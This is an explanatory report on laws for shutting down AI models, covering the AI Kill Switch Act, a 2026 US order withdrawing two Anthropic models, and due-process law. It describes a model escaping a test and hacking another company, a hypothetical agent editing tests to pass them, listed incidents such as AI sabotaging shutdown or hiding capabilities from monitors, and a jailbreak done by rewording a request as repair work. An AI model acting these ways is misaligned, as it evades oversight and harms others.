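# Objections to mandatory AI shutdown powers, and the evidence on whether shutdown can be enforced

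## What a shutdown mandate requires

A shutdown mandate is a law that requires the developer of an AI model to be able to stop it, lets officials order the developer to stop it, or does both. The shutdown mechanism is popularly called a "kill switch". Refineries and chemical plants already have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from that precedent.

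No US federal law requires AI developers to keep a working means of shutdown, but two events in the summer of 2026 pushed legislators towards such a requirement. On 12 June, a Commerce Department directive (the June 2026 order) led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. At that time, Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so the technology was subject only to state laws and general-purpose statutes, Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

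### Duties, orders and the thing to be stopped

A shutdown mandate can include a capability duty, an order power, or both. The capability duty obliges a developer to build and maintain the means of stopping a model. If the mandate includes only this duty, the company decides whether to use them. The order power lets an official require the developer to slow, restrict or stop the model, but without a capability duty the developer may be unable to comply. Fire law includes both, since the owner of a theatre must install alarms and exits, and a fire marshal may close the building.

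Whether anyone can carry out a shutdown order depends on where the model runs. A model is essentially its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run it when combined with its architecture. Users reach a hosted model over the internet. Its inference, the computing that produces answers or actions, happens on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so whoever controls the servers can stop it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run or change a copy. Switching off the developer's servers does not stop those copies. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using accounts, complicate the hosted case because they may change other people's systems before anyone stops them.

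Full shutdown is also only the most extreme option. Graduated measures stop short of it, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or suspending some accounts. Feldgoise and colleagues add a second scale, the intervention level, which is the layer at which someone stops the model: the account, the software, the cloud, the chip, the network or the power supply. Each level has an owner with the technical control to act there, who may not be the developer. Steps at each level can also be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or shut down entirely. Broader steps do more collateral damage. To issue a sensible order, an official therefore has to know where the incident comes from, which step would halt it with the least disruption, who can take that step and how to check that it worked.

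### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House record lists it as H.R. 9917. On 30 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

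The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment and revisit them every year. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A company would be a "covered entity" if it operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers that technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Operators that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

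A technology lawyer named Bhargava told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue floor, which should reassure businesses that only deploy someone else's model. The floor may also unintentionally exempt new models for a time. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released this spring earned nothing last year, so its developer would have no duty for it until the following January at the earliest. Reading "technology" as a whole product line avoids this gap, but the bill does not settle which reading applies.

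The system itself must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, valued at the US market price for cloud computing as the Secretary determines it. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, the threshold is 50 million chip-hours, and it doubles if the price halves. As computing gets cheaper, increasingly large models would fall below the threshold unless the Secretary changed the definition in an annual update.

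A covered entity would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference of the system;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

Terminating access and stopping inference only partly overlap. A company could terminate every customer's access while its own staff kept using the model, whereas stopping inference ends the computation itself. The bill does not define "shut down." The term can hardly mean deletion, because a company under an emergency order must preserve the model's weights, so it seems to mean a reversible stop.

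The bill gives graduated measures less weight than its publicity suggests. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, but throttling is not among the bill's four mandatory capabilities. It is on a separate list of measures that the Secretary must *consider* requiring, along with cutting a model's allocation of computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could comply with the bill by considering all this and then requiring only the four mandatory capabilities.

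The order power depends on a covered incident, which is any of four occurrences outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws):

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
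- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives examples of the last of these. A system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", change its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subvert a monitoring mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights.

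The list is broad because only the second kind of occurrence requires any harm. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. Read literally, the agent has pursued an unintended goal, and its developer would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Any restraint would come more from judges and officials than from the definition. A court might well read the general phrase in light of the graver examples that follow it, and an order must still be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

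The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident *has occurred*. A credible risk of an incident can justify graduated measures under the department's rules, but not an emergency order. The order power is therefore narrower than the one described by Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whom Lieu's office quotes in support of the bill. He describes a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". A dangerous capability does not count as an incident either. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the June 2026 order, in which it says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two models with advanced hacking abilities. The new power would not have applied to those models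 if their abilities had caused no harm and they had neither escaped control nor hidden anything.

Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must carry it out, preserve the weights and the system's activity data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit, data or on-site inspection, and reports to Congress. The company may appeal, but petitioning the department does not suspend the order. The penalty is up to $2 million a day for violating the section and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher maximum, a company at the $500 million revenue floor would owe a year of qualifying revenue after 25 days.

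Officials could not shut down a system themselves, because every step goes through the company. DW, the German broadcaster, also notes in its explainer on the bill that even if Congress passes it, the scheme will depend on profit-driven firms cooperating.

### A model kept in-house, and a model that escapes a test

Two cases strain these definitions, and the July breach at OpenAI involved both of them.

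It is unclear whether the bill covers a very capable model that its developer uses only internally, for instance to write code or do research. A company with no outside customers for any AI system is plainly not a covered entity, but a company might sell one model to the public and keep a stronger one for itself. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, and the sponsors' own statement supports that reading by referring to "a deployed AI model". The wording also allows a wider reading. The public model makes the company a covered entity, and the duty then extends to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include any system the company has built above the $100 million threshold. The in-house model would then need a shutdown capability too. The drafters more likely intended the narrow reading, since the definition of a covered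 entity ties both the outside customers and the revenue to "such technology", meaning the same system each time. One added sentence would settle the question. The Secretary might also settle it by rule, because the bill directs the department to weigh a technology's capabilities and deployment when it updates the definitions, but a company would surely contest a rule that dropped the requirement of outside customers.

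A model being tested on whether it can break into computers might escape the test and break into other people's machines. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. The department could argue that this testing ended when the environment stopped controlling the model, so whatever the model did on other people's machines was not part of it. The company could answer that the evaluation was still running, and that the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". The department's argument seems stronger, because the exclusion lets companies provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report every instance, and breaking into a stranger's servers is not safe.

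The conduct must also fit one of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI said that its evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast, which cites Roll Call. A model that hacks when told to hack is arguably pursuing the goal its developer set, only in the wrong place. The department would have a stronger case if it relied on any safety restriction that the model altered or any monitoring it evaded. It would also have to deal with the in-house problem, since OpenAI had not released the model. Lieu's office says that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" this breach, but it is doubtful that the Secretary could have issued an order over it under the bill as drafted.

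The bill probably does not cover open-weight models, because putting weights online for download is hard to describe as offering a hosted service or a programming interface. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect these models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A company that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model could still qualify through its sales, but its duty would concern the service it runs. The exclusion may not be permanent, because the department must consider how companies make weights available each time it revises the definitions.

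### Other proposals

An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Before training a model that would take more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered training as well as use and extended to copies and derivatives under the developer's control. Because the duty began before training, it would have applied even to a model that was never released. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or run a model. The state attorney general could have sued and asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown on his or her own authority. *Outcry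 from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) reports that large AI companies opposed the bill even without such a power.

Two years later the same governor moved towards a stronger power with executive order N-9-26, of 18 September 2026. In it he convened a group of experts and asked, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure that a dangerous model could be shut down before it did more harm. The order did not shut down any model or give any agency the authority to do so. In response, on 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that developers have verified containment protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not define an emergency. The legislature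 would have to turn the recommendations into law.

Congress might limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would as introduced stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. That list does not include shutdown, but a state that cannot require incident reports would learn of emergencies late. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill's text had not changed to match by the end of the month.

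Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would make AI companies build an emergency off button for superintelligent models (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, 2026). The bill is most likely S. 5417, the one Senate bill that Feldgoise and colleagues list among the kill-switch proposals. On 15 September, three AI bills were in Congress, none with a date for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). The next day Kennedy brought his bill to the floor and asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He told reporters on 17 September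 that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy" (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name requiring developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to his release, which Targeted News Service carried. In the UK Parliament, the idea was proposed as an amendment in 2026.

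Article 93 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". This is the language of product safety, which treats a model as something a company sells and can withdraw from sale. The Commission can enforce such a request with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers over these models took effect in August 2026. The Act also requires some high-risk AI systems to let a human interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but it puts no specific duty on developers of general-purpose models to build the means of withdrawing them. EU law on those models is the reverse of SB 1047 in that it lets officials demand withdrawal without requiring developers to prepare for it.

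| Measure | Duty to build the means of stopping | Who may order what | Trigger | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Yes, four capabilities | Secretary of Homeland Security: a proportionate response, up to full shutdown | A covered incident has occurred | In House committee, 30 November 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Yes, from before training | Nobody directly; the attorney general could seek a court injunction | A violation of the act | Vetoed, September 2024 |
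| California recommendations | Yes, verified containment protocols | The state: immediate shutdown | An emergency | Proposed, 18 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | None specific to general-purpose models | European Commission: restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where "necessary and appropriate" | In force |

### The objections

Critics object to the variety in that table. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified all remain "dangerously unclear". Critics also raise six objections to mandates as such, however they are drafted.

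One objection is that an order denies due process if it binds a company before any neutral body has heard the company's side. Another is that shutting down a system people use to write, read and ask questions restricts free expression. Many critics also expect governments to misuse the power against companies they dislike or answers they don't want the public to see. Security specialists worry that any mechanism that lets an official stop a model at once could let an attacker do the same. Defenders of open-weight models fear that developers would have to stop publishing weights if they were answerable for every copy. The economic objection is that a mandate would deter investment, burden smaller firms and expose businesses to the sudden loss of a model they depend on. Paul made part of this argument in the Senate when he warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood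 the technology.

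## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Most arguments about shutdown orders concern events that have not happened yet, but the June 2026 order is an actual case. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes it as the first time a government's intervention suspended general access to an AI model. The Commerce Department had the power to order the shutdown, but Anthropic had no duty to maintain the means to carry it out, so the department had to rely on Anthropic having them.

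### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, blocked anything that looked like potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in cyber defence.

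Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. Any such approval was informal. An executive order of 2 June had called for a process to assess new models' hacking abilities, but agencies had until August to set it up, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

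The dispute began two days after the launch. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

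The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By that night Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, while its other models kept running.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He did not tell the company to switch anything off. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

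A foreign person, for this purpose, is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The term covers an engineer in Toronto, a student in Ohio on a visa and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the student. Many American business customers also employ foreigners, and Anthropic could not see which employee was typing. Because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone.

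Lutnick may have wanted the order to take the models offline. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Amodei said that the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the call. If it is accurate, the nationality rule was meant to force the shutdown, because a licence requirement that a company cannot meet in time works as a ban. The administration also refused a British request for an exemption, although the UK's AI Security Institute had been testing the models when it lost access.

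### The legal basis, step by step

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually, BIS publishes a list of controlled items and exporters check their products against it. BIS can act faster by using an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

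*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions that Lutnick's letter cited. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before. The other is section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

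These provisions bind Anthropic only if the regulations control the model and serving it to a foreigner counts as exporting it, and both conditions are doubtful.

The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights arguably fit that definition. The Biden administration put them on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule. Mayer Brown says if Lutnick's letter controls the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, it would be the first to do so. The letter also does not identify the other items that the model is supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.

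Whether serving the model counts as an export is a harder question. Export law covers sending an item abroad. Under its deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. The rule makes sense for a foreign engineer who studies a secret design in California and can carry the knowledge home, and for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights. An ordinary user is in a different position, because they send prompts and receive replies while the weights stay on the server.

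Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not a "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry has relied on and which were still on the bureau's website in June. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that the House thought BIS lacked this authority, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

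The government has two possible replies. The first is that a rival could be trained through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so it is badly placed to insist that answers give nothing away. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that access to a chat window should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The analogy is persuasive as a reading of the rule, but it would weaken if distillation became much easier than reverse engineering.

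The other reply, which Rozenshtein develops, is that individual answers can be controlled technology. Working attack code could be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool, and nobody doubts that the user receives it. This theory fits the government's worry better than the distillation theory does. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers to questions about cooking. To justify a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and concludes that the case would then depend on a disputed fact.

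The order's worldwide scope is a separate weakness. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that ground against every foreigner in every country. The government could instead justify the worldwide scope under the interim-controls section, but that section has its own process of interagency review and public notice, and it is unclear whether Commerce followed that process.

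Overall, the government's position looks reasonable for employees who handle the weights and weak for customers who only send prompts.

### A cyber weapon or a routine bug fix

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. He said officials had warned Anthropic of a jailbreak and Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks said the warning came from a trusted partner of both sides and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the order was a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

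Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak.

On 30 June, Anthropic conceded that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also find all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

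The public had little evidence for checking either version. In his letter, which reporters obtained three days later, Lutnick asserted a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. Amazon's report was not public. Hoefer (2026) observed at the time, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that almost everything known was second-hand and that much of it came from parties with a stake in the matter. Amazon's role was also disputed. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised only broad concerns about advanced models, but a White House official told WIRED that Jassy had called the Treasury Secretary directly about Fable's vulnerabilities.

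The best independent evidence came from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who had held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. Anthropic asked her to review the Amazon report (Fortune, 2026), and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In her post for Luta Security, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a plain request for a security review but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several more steps by hand to turn the results into test scripts. Moussouris thought the model was doing what defenders need.

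Her account is specific, and she appears to be the only outside expert who had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and a reader who cannot see the report has to trust her summary. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The letter shows what the profession thought of the policy, but it adds little about the report's contents because the signatories had apparently not seen the report.

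The government's defenders could accept all of Moussouris's facts and still object that a change of wording got past a safeguard Anthropic had called its strongest ever, and that the next person to try might have aimed at something worse than planted bugs. Anthropic answers that it sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique got into this margin without reaching anything dangerous. Its comparison with weaker models supports that answer for the flaws in the report, but does not measure what a skilled attacker could have obtained from Fable with the same technique against real software with undiscovered flaws. Mowshowitz, who thought the government's case absurd, proposed testing whether the technique could get Fable to exploit unpatched code that only Mythos had managed to exploit.

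The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer distinguishes a test of incremental risk, based on whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, from a test of capability, based only on whether the model has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's comparison is a strong defence under the incremental test but almost irrelevant under the capability test. One argument for the capability test is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, but the test would cover nearly every advanced model. Lutnick did not explain in his letter which test he had used.

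Another justification for the order has little supporting evidence. Semafor reported that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later traced the worry to a brief incident from weeks earlier.

### The terms of the reversal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access this way. The model with fewer safeguards came back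 first because the government could vet its users. Axios reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

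Anthropic's own post the same day listed what it would do:

- give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response;
- set up dedicated teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing;
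- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented some of these promises as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and it had publicly supported mandatory outside testing even before the order. But it made the promises while its best product was off the market, and the threat to restore the controls remained. The order thus gave the government leverage over models that Anthropic had not yet built, as well as the two it covered.

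Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong, including the one whose supposed failure had led to the order. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any attempted fix would make the model less useful for defence.

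Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, a little over 18 days after it went offline. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access somewhat later.

### A lawsuit without a ruling, and twelve questions

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing the government over an earlier Pentagon blacklisting. Mowshowitz thought the company would probably win if a judge ruled on the merits, but that getting such a ruling would be hard and a lawsuit would mostly end the chance of a settlement.

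A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is American but its developers include Canadians working from Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. The company called the harm to its business "existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and breached both the main sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The complaint also raised a claim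 about the free flow of information.

Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had asked whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (reproduced by her firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The case ended without an answer, so a future challenger will have no judgment to rely on if Commerce cites the order as a precedent.

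Members of Congress had been asking similar questions. On 18 June, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and a deadline of 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding was, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order, what criteria would decide the models' return, and who would apply them. Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June, as reporters described them, set terms for Anthropic but gave no threshold that another developer could use to judge its own model. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks after signing the letter.

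### A cooperative company and a model that stayed put

The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, even when other companies' cloud platforms also sell access to it. Legal compulsion mattered, because Anthropic declined to withdraw the models voluntarily for most of Friday, then did so that evening under threat of penalties.

Everything else about the episode made shutdown easy. Anthropic controlled access to the model and chose to obey. The alleged danger came from people misusing Fable. Neither side suggested that the model would hide, copy itself or interfere with the shutdown, so its withdrawal is not evidence that a system that did those things could be shut down. The weights also stayed on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that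 open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to download them before Lutnick's letter arrived.

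## Whether shutdown orders deny due process

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth places the same limit on the states. Companies can invoke both. Due process usually means that officials must give notice and hear the other side before they act. Anthropic had no formal hearing before the June 2026 order, and critics say the proposed mandates would make that normal. Their argument has four premises:

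1. A shutdown order takes away valuable property or liberty.
2. Fairness normally requires notice and a hearing first.
3. The proposed laws let officials act first and review the order later.
4. The triggers are too vague for a company to contest, so a later hearing could not correct a mistake.

Much depends on the word "normally", because US courts have let officials act before a hearing in emergencies for more than a century.

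### What a company loses

A company under an emergency order would keep its model's weights but could not use them or earn income from them. Even a temporary loss like this can count as a deprivation of property. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people who had bought a stove and a stereo on credit were entitled to a hearing before officials seized the goods, even though they might have got them back later.

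The government could respond by citing *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), in which the Court distinguished a business's assets, which are property, from the activity of making a profit, which is not. It could then argue that a shutdown only interrupts profits. That argument seems weak for a full shutdown, because the weights are an asset and the order stops their owner from using them at all. It is more plausible for graduated measures, because a company that has to run its model a little more slowly may have lost only some sales.

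Even the smallest company the bill covers, with revenue of $500 million a year, would lose about $1.4 million in sales for each day offline.

### When officials may act before a hearing

The Supreme Court's general test for due process comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed his interest in the money against the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. It also considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help. Eldridge lost because written medical reports decided most such cases, so an earlier hearing would have added little, and because he would receive the missing payments if he won later.

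An AI developer has a better case than Eldridge on most of these points. The bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order, and the United States is largely immune from damages claims over discretionary decisions. The risk of a mistake is also high. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a jailbreak was dangerous. In a dispute like that, an hour with the company's engineers could change an official's mind.

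The government's interest in speed varies widely. An agent that is breaking into one server after another could do most of its damage before a hearing began. The government has much less reason to hurry when a model hid an ability from a monitor six weeks ago and its developer has already taken it offline for repair.

Courts have been most willing to let the government act without a prior hearing when delay could hurt the public. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), health inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they judged putrid. The Supreme Court did not require a hearing first, because bad food might reach the public while the parties argued and because the owner could sue afterwards if the poultry had been sound.

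Mine closures are a closer match for a shutdown mandate. A 1977 federal law required inspectors to halt a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary of the Interior had to answer within five days. An order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld this scheme in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because it thought the criteria for closure were specific enough to control inspectors' decisions.

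Bank regulators can also act before holding a hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let them suspend a bank president even though he might wait 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found probable cause. The later hearing also has to come quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court allowed New York officials to suspend a harness-racing trainer after a horse failed a drug test, but ruled against the state because its law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards.

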